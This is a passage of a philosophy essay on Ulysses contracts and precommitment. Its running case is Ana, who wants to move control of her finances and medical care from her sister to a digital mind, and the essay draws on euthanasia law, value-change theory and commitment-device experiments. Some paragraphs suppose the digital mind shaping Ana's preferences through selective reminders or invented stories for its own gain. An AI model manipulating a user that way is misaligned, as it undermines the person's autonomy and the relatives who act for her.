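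Five bodies ruled on Arends's actions. The review committee found the two versions of the request contradictory and thought Mrs Cornel might have been resisting. A disciplinary board reprimanded Arends, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. A criminal court then acquitted her, and on 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and quashed the warning. In its summary, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) explained that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia, and may interpret it in light of the circumstances as well as the wording. Buijsen adds that, under the ruling, patients' statements no longer automatically withdraw the request if they are made after the patient has lost the ability to form a will. He criticises the Court for relying on old parliamentary papers and never mentioning fundamental rights, such as the right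 to life.

The earlier choice therefore prevailed, but only under narrow conditions. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and her behaviour may show that she is not in the condition she described. Asscher and van de Vathorst write in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (2020) that Dutch law requires a patient's earlier and current interests to agree. A doctor therefore couldn't lawfully end the life of someone as contented as Margo, though Asscher and van de Vathorst think the directive should morally prevail even then. Doctors may always decline, and such cases are rare. *No (true) right to die* reports that in 2022 six patients with advanced dementia received euthanasia based on a directive, compared with 282 people with dementia who could still ask for it themselves.

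Mrs Cornel was never going to recover and say whether Arends had done right. Her doctors had only her written request, what they and her family remembered, and the distress they saw. Ana isn't suffering, and she can read her directive and say what she now thinks of it. So although the Dutch ruling is famous for upholding an earlier choice, it gives Ana's sister very little support.

### Testing whether the old values are still hers

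In *Binding the Self*, Andrew Franklin-Hall (2023) proposes a test that might help Ana's sister, because it doesn't require the later self to have lost her mental capacity. He argues that a person has authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as what she wills when signing better expresses the values still attributable to her later than what she wills later does. The test therefore judges both the contract and her present instruction by the values that are hers now.

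This explains why the crew should leave Odysseus tied up. He still wants to get home while he listens to the Sirens, and keeping him tied serves that wish better than obeying his signals would. It also explains why nobody should hold Mark at 16 to the vow he made at 11 to avoid girls, since he will have given up the values behind it by then.

Franklin-Hall's 2024 paper argues that the later values are the measure because to value something is to hold a view about what is good for one's life, and one can reconsider that view. Weighing a person's old values against her new ones, as if she still held both, ignores that she has made up her mind. He makes an exception for people who aren't answerable for the change, meaning that it would make no sense to ask them why they changed their minds. One example, taken from Jaworska, is Mr O'Connor, a devout man whose faith faded as Alzheimer's disease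 took away his capacity for complex reasoning. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie on a patient in this position, who "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". If Mr O'Connor can no longer understand his old convictions, he has not revised them, and they still carry some weight.

People can be answerable for a change without having thought about it much. Don, another of Franklin-Hall's examples, once meant to stay a bachelor and is now happily married with a child. His former outlook feels alien to him, but he can still see what was attractive about it, so his present values count. Franklin-Hall says the same of people who let an ideal fade while they were busy with other things. If Ana drifted from her old view over hundreds of conversations without ever deciding to, she would still be answerable for the change.

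How the test applies to Ana depends on why she signed. Perhaps she wanted people who love her to make decisions about her body, and still does, but now finds explaining things to her sister tiring. In that case the directive reflects her values better than her request does, and her sister should refuse. Or perhaps she chose her sister as the most capable person she knew. If the digital mind does know her history better, handing over control serves the same value, and her sister should agree. A directive that gives reasons would help her sister tell these cases apart, so Ana could add a few lines about why she chose the people she did.

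Her reasons also matter on another account of what Ulysses contracts protect. People often defend psychiatric patients' contracts as self-government, a way for patients to manage their own illness. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (van Willigenburg, 2005) argues that they instead protect authenticity, by keeping a person guided by the deep concerns that make them who they are. If self-government is what matters, the sister's refusal is hard to defend, because Ana is giving clear instructions about her own affairs. Ana governed herself when she signed, but she is governing herself now too, so enforcing the contract on that ground would favour the earlier act only because it came first.

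Authenticity gives the sister a stronger argument, although it applies to less of the directive. Ana's wish for family at her bedside may well be part of who she is, but her view on who should pay the electricity bill probably isn't. Psychiatric patients can often tell from past episodes of illness which concerns they lose and later want back. Ana signed before anything similar had happened to her, so she had to guess which of her concerns were deepest, and she may have guessed wrong.

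### A patient who chose with the stimulator off

In one case, doctors could switch off the influence on a patient's preferences and ask him what he wanted. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had been receiving deep brain stimulation for three years. In this treatment, electrodes implanted in the brain deliver a current to relieve symptoms. The stimulation let him move but also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the current, his judgment returned but he could not leave his bed, and they could find no setting that preserved both his judgment and his ability to move.

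That left him to choose between living in a nursing home, clear-minded but severely disabled, and living in a psychiatric ward, able to move about but manic. His doctors judged him competent when he was not receiving stimulation, so they asked him then. He chose the manic state, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

This case is a problem for anyone who expects the unaffected self to reject the affected one. While the man was clear-headed, he preferred a life in which he would no longer be clear-headed. Ana might likewise have accepted beforehand that she would grow attached to a digital mind, and even trust it more than her sister, if it gave her something she wanted badly enough. A standing choice to keep decisions with her sister is only one of the choices she could have made.

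The case also shows how hard it is to find a neutral moment to ask. With the stimulator off, the man was confined to bed, which may have made movement seem more important than it otherwise would. This resembles Schelling's worry about judging pain while free of it. Still, the doctors had good reason to ask him then, because he was competent only with the stimulator off. Ana, by contrast, is competent whether or not she has just talked with the digital mind. Even after a month away from it, she would keep whatever she had learned and perhaps much of what she had come to care about.

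### Giving every self some weight

If neither Ana has sole authority, perhaps both should count. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes something like this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He suggests that people whose values change should treat their past, present and future selves rather like members of a group when making decisions. Each self gives every option a score, called its utility. The person multiplies each self's score by the weight that self deserves, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest expected total.

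Some made-up scores for Ana show how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only two selves to consider:

| | Score for keeping her sister in charge | Score for handing over to the digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ana when she signed | 10 | 2 |
| Ana now | 4 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 7 | 5.5 |
| Average with three-quarters of the weight on Ana now | 5.5 | 7.25 |

Her sister stays if the weights are equal and goes if the present gets more weight. Pettigrew doesn't claim that rationality dictates a single correct set of weights. Leaving the weights open is reasonable for someone making their own decision, but Ana and her sister would probably choose different weights and so still disagree.

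Counting the preferences of Ana's future selves makes the decision harder. She may grow content with either outcome, so each decision creates future selves who will approve of it. A digital mind could also increase the number of selves who favor Ana's new preference just by keeping that preference in place over time.

Giving more weight to preferences held for longer would favour Ana's sister. But Franklin-Hall imagines a permanently unconscious patient who for many years wanted doctors to prolong his life, then changed his mind a year ago. If each year of wanting counted equally, the older wish would win, which seems plainly wrong. Franklin-Hall uses the case against theories on which satisfying past desires is good for a person, but it is just as much a problem for weighting preferences by years. Pettigrew can avoid the problem by giving past selves less weight, but then Ana's earlier preference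 would lose too.

Another proposal, in Hallich's *Ulysses revisited* (2024), makes the rightness of enforcing a psychiatric Ulysses contract depend on whether the patient consents in retrospect. If the patient doesn't, enforcement turns out to have been wrong, though the doctors can still have been justified and so shouldn't be blamed. This makes good sense for a patient who recovers in a few weeks and can look back. But Ana may never look back from outside the digital mind's influence, and her sister would have to act without knowing whether she was doing wrong.

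### When none of the old values remain

Franklin-Hall's test is the most useful of these answers for Ana's sister, because it can justify a refusal while Ana is competent and calm. But the case for following Ana's directive weakens as the digital mind changes more of her values. If it has changed only some of them, the directive may express the rest better than her request does, which would give her sister grounds to refuse. If it has replaced them all, and Ana is answerable for the change, her request fits everything she cares about and the directive has no authority. This is unwelcome because people who sign such directives probably fear complete change most.

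Franklin-Hall has good reason to accept this, since the same feature stops Don's old friends from pulling him back into bachelor life. Anyone who defends binding to protect the earlier Ana needs a reply that doesn't also condemn Don.

The defender might argue that Ana never revoked her old values, because the digital mind took them from her much as dementia took Mr O'Connor's faith. Those values would then still be attributable to her, even if she hardly felt drawn to them. Franklin-Hall leaves room for this argument when he remarks that a person's authentic view may have to be free of manipulation, though he doesn't pursue the point. But Ana can still understand her old view and argue about it, which on his account makes her answerable for dropping it. The defender therefore has to add that people aren't answerable for a change if what produced it would have worked just as well without any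 good reasons behind it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which is some evidence that AI can change people in this way.

The added condition would spare Don if marriage and fatherhood gave him real reasons to change. It might not spare everything in Ana's directive, because she may have picked up her trust in family long before she could assess the reasons for it. Her sister would also need a way to tell which kind of change had occurred.

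Another reply is that the directive should take effect sooner, because Franklin-Hall's test supports it while Ana still holds most of her old values. It might take effect as soon as she stops consulting her sister about money. The drawback is that her sister would then be overruling her on smaller matters, when Ana may simply have found a better source of advice.

The defender can also point out that Ana's wish benefits the system whose influence may have produced it, since she wants to give that system control of her money and medical care. A lawyer who had visited her every day for two years and then received the same powers would arouse the same suspicion even if Ana's values had changed completely, so such a change doesn't defeat the argument. The argument doesn't apply to Don, unless his wife persuaded him to marry in order to get his savings.

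But it is an argument against the digital mind, and it gives Ana's sister no special claim. If Ana asked to transfer both sets of decisions to a cousin who had never dealt with the system, her sister could not refuse on this ground.

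## Telling a shaped preference from a legitimate change of mind

Ana's sister has to ask how Ana came to want something new. Proof that the digital mind influenced Ana wouldn't be enough to discount the new preference, because teachers, friends and good books also change what people want, and people accept those changes as legitimate. She has to decide whether this particular influence takes away the authority that Ana's latest decision would normally have. Critics of precommitment expect enforcers like her to mistake disagreement for manipulation.

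### What a binding can silence

Suppose a slaveholder in 1840 hears that abolitionists are winning over men like him. He signs a paper forbidding his brother to free anyone on the estate, even if he himself later begs for it, because by then the abolitionists will have manipulated him. Ten years later he is ashamed and wants to free everyone, but his brother reads him the paper. Whatever he says about cruelty and justice is what he predicted he would say, so arguing more sincerely only makes him sound more manipulated.

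His paper would deserve no respect anyway, because of what it does to the people he enslaves. But it is also a bad way to treat him, and Ana's directive has the same form. She signed it before she had lived with a digital mind and asked her sister to discount what she would say afterwards. A vow never to support legal rights for digital minds would carry a similar risk. If some digital minds can suffer, the people who spend the most time with them might be the first to notice, but whoever enforces their vows would already have been told to disregard what they say.

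Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, argues that a person's later self has a "right to an open present" against the earlier self, and may veto plans that it no longer shares. The earlier self has more power over the person's life only because it comes first, and Viganò doesn't think this entitles it to stop the later self from living by its own principles. For example, a young athlete may train for a professional career, but she should also get enough education to do something else if she stops caring about sport.

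This right counts against Ana's directive, but it would count just as much against a permanent handover to the digital mind, because the objection is to irrevocable decisions, whichever self makes them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work gives another reason to doubt that the earlier Ana knew enough to bind the later one. For Paul, a transformative experience teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. Two years with a digital mind might be another. Beforehand, Ana could picture a machine flattering her, but she couldn't know what it is like to have a companion that never tires of her questions.

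Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what others tell her about it. Harman also discusses the worry that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. People who have grown attached to a digital mind may be unreliable witnesses for much the same reason.

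Agnes Callard's work on aspiration shows how people can rationally change their values without knowing quite where they will end up. A student may take a music course because she finds symphonies dull but suspects that she is missing something. She can't yet explain what is good about them, which is why she needs the course. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest on a value the person only vaguely understands so far. If an enforcer demanded a full justification, the student would have to leave the course. Ana might likewise sense that the digital mind helps her think about her health but be unable to say how.

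In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good. Ana's sister could prevent a legitimate change without any AI, by holding Ana to a directive she has outgrown.

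### How much people change anyway

Ana would probably have changed in some ways even if she had never spoken to a digital mind, and she probably didn't expect to. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they would change over the next ten. Throughout adult life, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported having gone through. This was true of personality, basic values such as success and security, and simple preferences, including who their best friend was.

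Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on participants' memories of themselves, which may exaggerate change. But Quoidbach and colleagues had checked their results against an American survey that gave 3,808 people the same personality test twice, roughly a decade apart. On a measure where 1 would mean no change, the survey's two sets of answers agreed at 0.52, compared with 0.51 for people recalling their past selves and 0.65 for people predicting their future ones. People seem to have recalled about the right amount of change and predicted too little. The comparison is a little rough, since the survey used different people and a different questionnaire, and it covered only personality.

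People also underestimate change in others. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents rated personality traits as changing less than almost all the others. Yet long-running surveys of 166,971 people showed that personality changed about as much as income, self-esteem or health, and often more. Ana's sister may therefore be too quick to look for an outside cause when Ana seems different.

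People can overpay when they misjudge how much their tastes will change. In one experiment by Quoidbach and colleagues, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier play the following week. A directive carries a similar risk, because Ana gives up some of her later freedom to secure something she may no longer want.

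Her directive also covers medical care, where researchers have tracked people's actual choices. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences for care near the end of life. Studies with more frequent assessments found more change, so asking patients only twice probably misses much of it. Changes tended to be associated with patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis.

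Dutch evidence suggests the opposite. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed people with advance directives for six years. About every eighteen months, they asked those who had been through an event such as an illness or bereavement whether their preferences had changed. Each time, about 97% or 98% said their views had stayed the same or grown stronger.

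These people had unusually settled opinions, since they belonged either to a right-to-die society or to a Christian patients' association. They also judged for themselves whether their preferences had changed, whereas the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed mostly compared what patients said on different occasions. The two methods can give different results. In each period, between 6% and 10% of the right-to-die members who had been through such an event changed their directive or wrote a new one, though fewer than 2% said their preferences had changed.

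If Ana gives a different answer about her medical care after two years, the change is only weak evidence against the digital mind. Her newer answer isn't necessarily better, either. Someone who changes her mind about resuscitation every few months may be glad to have a relative who steadies her. And Ana is no better at predicting how she will feel now than she was when she signed, so she may well overestimate how long her trust in the digital mind will last.

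### Testing how the preference arose

Doctors and courts already assess decision-making capacity, so Ana's sister could begin by asking whether Ana still understands what she is deciding. That test would flag someone in a manic episode, but not a lucid man who signs his savings over to a digital mind because it has convinced him that his daughter is stealing from him. A person can also fail the test while expressing a wish that is their own. If the Parkinson's patient who chose stimulation while competent had asked for it again while manic, he would have failed, even though he was only repeating his earlier decision.

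The case of the man with the daughter suggests checking whether lies shaped the preference. Deception is perhaps the best reason to set a preference aside, because people who learn they were deceived often want to set aside the preference that resulted. But a digital mind could shape a preference without deception. It could accurately remind Ana, at well-chosen moments, of every appointment her sister forgot, and never mention the ones she kept.

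A broader version of this test would flag any influence that bypassed Ana's reasoning, but that is too broad. An antidepressant can restore a person's wish to live without going through her reasoning, and few people would say that the wish isn't hers.

Her sister might ask instead whether Ana would have changed her mind without the digital mind. The evidence on ordinary change shows how hard that is to answer for one person, and even a precise answer could mislead. A woman's interest in astronomy can be legitimate even if she would never have developed it without one teacher. Conversely, suppose a quarrel would have ended Ana and her sister's trust within a month, but the digital mind ended it a week sooner with an invented story. Ana would have changed her mind anyway, but her actual preference rests on a lie.

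A month away from the digital mind would remove its most fleeting effects, such as the brief shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found. Other effects might last longer, like a chatbot's changes to people's moral ratings, which Teng and colleagues still found two weeks later. But some legitimate preferences also fade with time away. A man whose support group helps him want to stay sober may want a drink after a month without it, but his wish to stay sober is still his own even if he needs the group to keep it.

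Her sister could also use transcripts to show Ana how the system had influenced her, and ask whether she approves. This has the advantage of leaving the judgment to Ana, but an influence that changes what people want can also change what they think of the influence. A cult member may know exactly how the group recruited her and be grateful for it. People can also disapprove of the process and have good reason to keep the result. A former smoker who learns that a health campaign exaggerated its figures may be furious but still have no desire to smoke again.

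It is easier to check whether the influencer gains, because this doesn't require knowing what Ana was thinking. But influencers can also gain from legitimate influence. A piano teacher gains when a pupil falls in love with the piano, and a surgeon may earn a fee by persuading a patient to have an operation she needs. A company that sells subscriptions gains from almost any preference that keeps Ana talking. Influence can also be objectionable when nobody profits from it, as with the chatbot that altered people's moral ratings.

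In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann proposes a different criterion as a starting point: how far the person directed the change, and whether she could still slow, stop or redirect it. In one example, someone becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody forced the videos on the person, but the person never set out to love jazz either.

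Ana's two years look much the same. She could have closed the conversation on any evening, but she never set out to replace her sister. The criterion also works poorly for new parents, who can hardly slow or redirect their love for a baby and would resent the suggestion that this made the love suspect.

None of these tests can settle Ana's case alone, but some deserve more weight than others. If the digital mind lied to Ana about something that mattered to her decision, and stood to gain from the lie, her sister has a strong reason to refuse at least until Ana has heard the truth. Her sister can check both facts without having to judge Ana's new values worse than her old ones. If Ana still makes the same request after a month away, it deserves some credit, but not enough to outweigh such a lie. If her sister finds no deception, she has to fall back on Franklin-Hall's question of which choice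 better expresses the values Ana still has.

### Why later contentment proves little

Ana's sister should not rely on how Ana would feel afterwards, because whatever changed Ana's preferences may also have produced her approval of the change. Elster remarks that almost any upbringing can go on until it produces its own justification. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a story from the writer A. J. Liebling about an old clown from a French circus family who explained on television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that people now disapproved of such things. He blessed his father for doing it. His gratitude may have been sincere, but the injury had helped to form the person who felt it.

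Later gratitude for a decision can be reasonable and still fail to justify it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, sets aside easy cases, such as a drug that would make people happy with terrible choices, and considers a 14-year-old who is deciding whether to have a baby. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it, and she won't be mistaken to feel that way. But she doesn't love that child yet, and she has good reasons to wait until she is older. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable later without having been reasonable earlier, because what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love. Similarly, Ana may have good reason to be glad of the digital mind once she is attached to it, and her sister may still have had good reason to refuse the handover.

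The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love a different child. Policymakers face the same difficulty with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) points out that some nudges produce the preferences by which people later judge them. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who has no wish to switch after an automatic scheme enrols her in a cheap health plan. In a parallel world, the scheme enrols her in a different plan, and she is content with that one.

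If Mary will approve of whichever plan she is given, no one can use her approval to choose between them. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about life-changing choices, after which people may be happy whichever option they chose.

Howard thinks later attitudes have some value, but that people should compare them across all the relevant futures. The clown's father considered how his son would feel about having broken legs, but forgot to consider how his son would feel about having sound ones. If Ana would be content with either her sister or the digital mind in charge, her contentment doesn't favor either option, and her sister must decide on other grounds. If Ana would be content with her sister in charge but would bitterly regret the handover, her sister has some evidence against the handover. Harman has some doubts about relying even on that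 pattern.

### How many refusals would be wrong

An enforcer who knows that every test makes mistakes may still use the best one available. How much this harms people who have legitimately changed their minds depends on something the enforcer can't learn from the test.

Suppose that 100 people with directives like Ana's ask for release. In 30 cases, a digital mind has shaped the person's preference in a way that leaves it without authority. The other 70 people have legitimately changed their minds. A test catches 80% of the shaped requests and wrongly flags 20% of the legitimate ones, which is probably generous given how easily each criterion goes wrong. If the enforcers refuse every flagged request, they rightly refuse 24 of the 30 and wrongly refuse 14 of the 70, so 37% of the 38 requests they refuse are legitimate. They also release six people they should have held.

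It would be natural for these enforcers to suppose that a test with 80% accuracy makes 80% of their refusals right. The true figure is 63%, and it moves a long way as the share of shaped requests changes:

| Shaped requests out of 100 | Shaped requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong | Shaped requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 83% | 1 |
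| 10 | 8 | 18 | 69% | 2 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 4 |
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 37% | 6 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 10 |
| 70 | 56 | 6 | 10% | 14 |

If *s* is the shaped share of all requests, the share of refusals that are wrong is 0.2(1 − *s*) ÷ [0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)]. When one in five requests is shaped, a refusal is as likely to be wrong as right. Below that share, the enforcers refuse more legitimate requests than shaped ones, even though the test's error rates are unchanged.

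Nobody knows which row describes requests like Ana's. Most of the effects in the chatbot trials were small, and some of the change was probably learning, which suggests a low share of shaped preferences among everyone who talks with a digital mind. But people who ask to put a digital mind in charge of their lives are unusual, and the share among them could be far higher. The error rates are just as uncertain. Measuring them would require requests already known to be shaped or legitimate, and the only way to sort requests is with the criteria being tested.

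The enforcers could require two tests to flag a request before refusing it. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, the two together would catch about 19 of the 30 shaped requests and wrongly flag about 3 of the 70 legitimate ones. Only 13% of refusals would then be wrong, but about 11 shaped requests would get through, compared with six under one test. In practice, the two tests would often be wrong about the same people. Someone whose attachment to a digital mind survives a month away will probably also approve of how it came about, whether or not the system manipulated her.

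Whether 14 wrong refusals are too many depends on what a refusal does to people. If they can ask again after a month, most of them lose little, and the delay may be worth it to stop 24 others from signing away their savings. If the refusal is final, 14 people remain bound for life by a choice they had good reason to give up.

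## Choosing a binding: removing options, raising costs, adding delay

A wrong refusal does less harm if the person can ask again in a month, so Ana has to decide how tightly to bind herself as well as whom to trust. Her directive now relies on two people saying no. She could also put part of her savings in a trust she can't draw on, set a penalty for changing her mind, or require a waiting period. Each would have a different downside if her later wish turned out to be a good one, and a digital mind that knew about them would find some easier to get around than others.

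### Elster's methods

Elster's 1979 list of precommitment methods, which Rothwell quotes, has three groups. People can change their options, by making an act impossible or by changing its rewards. For example, a smoker can make smoking impossible for a while by going for a long walk in the mountains, where there are no cigarettes. She can also tell her friends that she is quitting, so that they will make sarcastic comments if she smokes. The second group changes a person's own character, by strengthening willpower or altering a particular desire. The third changes the information that reaches the person, by acquiring new beliefs or avoiding certain signals. Elster's 2000 book adds delay, which leaves an option open but makes the person wait for it.

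The strictest binding makes the act impossible. Ana could put her savings in a trust that no AI system may manage, much as some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. The danger is an emergency she didn't foresee. Rothwell discusses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's case of a drinker at a party who has handed over his car keys. His child then falls ill, and everyone else there is drunk or has no licence. Rothwell replies that a binding can turn out badly and still be a binding, which is true but doesn't remove the danger. Elster thought that making an act impossible usually demanded too great a sacrifice. The trust also leaves gaps. It holds only what Ana owned when she set it up, so a digital mind could manage everything she earns afterwards, and it could coach her on what to ask the trustees for.

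Changing the rewards is gentler, and Elster counted it among the most useful methods. But a penalty deters Ana only while she cares about it. If she has told her friends that she will never hand her affairs to a machine, their teasing will matter less once she finds the machine better company than they are. She will care about money for longer, but if the handover would cost her $2,000, the digital mind might truthfully point out that it could save her that much in bank fees within three years. The penalty also applies even if her change of mind is legitimate.

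Elster also favoured altering a particular desire, and he suggested combining this with outside pressure. The pressure gets a person to perform a series of acts, which in time come naturally. Ana might agree to buy her old friend dinner whenever she skips a Sunday call with her sister about her health. After a year she may look forward to the calls. This works on the change in her preferences, whereas a trust or a penalty only obstructs what she tries to do once they have changed. But Ana talks to the digital mind seven times a week and to her sister only once. She would also be training herself to rely on her sister, which is a mistake if her sister gives bad advice.

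She could instead try to change her beliefs, for example by convincing herself that all AI companions are liars. That would leave her worse informed, and a few honest answers from a companion might undo that belief.

One way to bind oneself is to avoid signals that could shape one's preferences, as Ulysses's crew did with wax in their ears. Ana could refuse to discuss her health or money with the digital mind and use it only for recipes and travel plans. She would lose any good advice it had on those subjects, and the precaution might not work. In the 28-day trial by Shi and colleagues, the preference for AI grew even in the free-choice group, which seldom used it for emotional support. A friend who has taken the system's advice can also pass it on to her.

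Delay looks like the mildest option. Elster observes in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007) that emotions tend to fade quickly, so an obstacle to acting at once can be an effective remedy. Public authorities rely on this when they make people wait before important decisions. People rarely impose such delays on themselves, and Elster suspects they may lack the means.

Ana can add a delay by asking her sister to wait 60 days before acting on any request. The wait would be a nuisance if a bill or an operation was urgent. The larger weakness is that the digital mind can talk to her on each of the 60 days. It could also encourage her to file a request early, just in case, so that the wait is over before she has made up her mind. She could prevent this by having a request lapse unless she repeats it at the end of the wait. Keeping the conversations from wearing her down is harder, and would probably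 require a break from them as well as a delay.

### Why anyone would pay to have fewer options

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) explained why a rational planner might pay to have an option removed, even though economists usually assume that an extra option can't hurt because a person can always ignore it.

Strotz's planner cares less about a pleasure or a pain the further off it is. If the weight the planner gives it falls by the same proportion with each extra day of delay, the plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow. But Strotz supposed that for most people the weight drops steeply at first and then levels off, so they make sensible plans for next week and abandon them when the week comes.

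As an example with made-up numbers, suppose Ana tends to talk with the digital mind past midnight. A late conversation has a value of 10 to her that night, and the tiredness has a value of −15 the next day. She gives a weight of 1 to what happens today, 0.6 to what happens tomorrow and 0.5 to what happens the day after.

| | Late conversation | Tiredness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen from the day before | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 | −1.5 |
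| Seen on the night | 10 × 1 = 10 | 15 × 0.6 = 9 | +1 |

The day before, Ana wants an early night, but when the time comes she wants to stay up. A day in advance, a lock that ends the conversation at eleven is therefore worth up to 1.5 to her, even though it only removes an option. If she discounted at a constant rate, the weight for the day after tomorrow would be 0.36, the late conversation would look worthwhile at both times, and she would have no use for the lock.

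People who foresee the problem can also manage without a binding, by making only plans they know they will carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning and thought it second best. He bound himself by taking his salary over twelve months, though he could have taken it over nine and earned the interest. His other examples of binding include savings clubs with poor returns, joining the army, and marriage "for the sake of 'settling down'". He expected people to regret such steps later, at least for a while, because a binding serves no purpose if nobody ever wants to escape it.

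Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He suggested that they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have. Suppose there is some chance that Ana will get a frightening diagnosis tomorrow, be unable to sleep, and value a late conversation at 30. On such a night, the lock would leave her 10.5 worse off, as judged the day before. If the chance is greater than one in eight, she is better off without the lock even if it is free.

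Ana's directive, unlike the lock, has to deal with a change in her preferences that may last. In Strotz's model a person's tastes stay the same and only the date moves, so by the next afternoon a tired Ana will probably wish that she had gone to bed. But if she comes to trust the digital mind more than her sister, she may never regret a handover. The Ana who signed the directive would have paid to remove that option and the later Ana would pay to restore it, so we can't use the calculation to decide whose preference should count.

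Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns running an estate, and he thought the ethical questions might have no answer. In practice, he would let people bind themselves as long as the binding didn't start for a couple of years, because their judgment is better when no immediate pleasure is at stake. Ana's directive comes fairly close to meeting that condition, but her request for a handover today does not. However, Strotz suggested this only for cases without risk or uncertainty, and Ana could hardly have been certain how two years with a digital mind would affect her.

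Some gradual drift does resemble the late nights. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes someone who wants a comfortable retirement but would always rather save next month. Skipping one deposit makes almost no difference, so the person skips them all and ends up with a result they would have rejected at every stage. Andreou considers Ulysses contracts particularly appropriate for such cases.

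Ana may lose touch with her sister in the same way. On any given evening, asking the digital mind is easier than calling her sister, and one missed call hardly matters. If she regrets losing touch two years later, a contract that made her keep calling would have been in her interest all along. If she is glad, she never had the problem Andreou describes.

### Savings, cigarettes and the gym

Laibson (2015) notes that when researchers offer people a binding, usually only a minority accept it, that participants rarely agree to pay much for one, and that businesses sell very few such products unless economists get involved. Uncertainty may explain part of this. Andreou adds that people can also procrastinate over the binding itself, because a suitable one is often hard to find and setting it up is another task they can put off.

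Those who do accept can benefit a good deal. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a Philippine bank to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had picked. About 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. That average includes everyone who declined, so the effect on those who accepted was presumably much larger. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future, like Strotz's planner, were more likely to open the account.

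In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a financial penalty for failing to quit smoking. Smokers in the Philippines could sign a contract to deposit money for six months and then take a urine test. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and the difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months. If the whole effect came from the people who signed, roughly a quarter of them quit because of the contract.

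The money was no longer at stake by the time of the surprise test, so the contract's effect had outlasted its penalty. Elster hoped outside pressure would work this way, supporting people until they no longer needed it. Even a temporary binding may therefore change Ana permanently, for better or worse.

Penalties can also make people worse off. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) randomly offered people on low incomes a savings account with regular instalments. They could choose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. The offer greatly increased average savings, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they may have chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. People whose answers suggested that they understood their own lack of self-control were less likely to open an account, but those who did tended to set higher penalties, and fewer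 of them defaulted.

Someone who stopped paying into the locked account just had less money locked away, whereas John's clients had to pay a penalty for failing. If a penalty is too weak, a person can therefore end up paying it without having been protected. Ana would be choosing her penalty before she had encountered the influence it was meant to withstand, so she would have even less to go on than John's clients, who had presumably tried to save before.

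Ana's signature may not show that she knew her own weaknesses, though her sister might argue that it does. *Who Chooses Commitment*, by Mariana Carrera and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,248 people. Many accepted contracts that would penalise them for going to the gym too rarely, and they did exercise more. But about half of those who took up a contract to go more often also took up one to go less often, and it is hard to see how both choices could reflect a considered view of the same weakness. Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand to mistaken beliefs about self-control and to people valuing the contracts rather haphazardly.

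Ana's directive still has value, since she wrote it for a particular purpose and nobody was offering it to her. But a signature is weak evidence of foresight. A reader would learn more from the lines about why she chose her sister, and from a second signature some months after the first.

### How strict a digital tool should be

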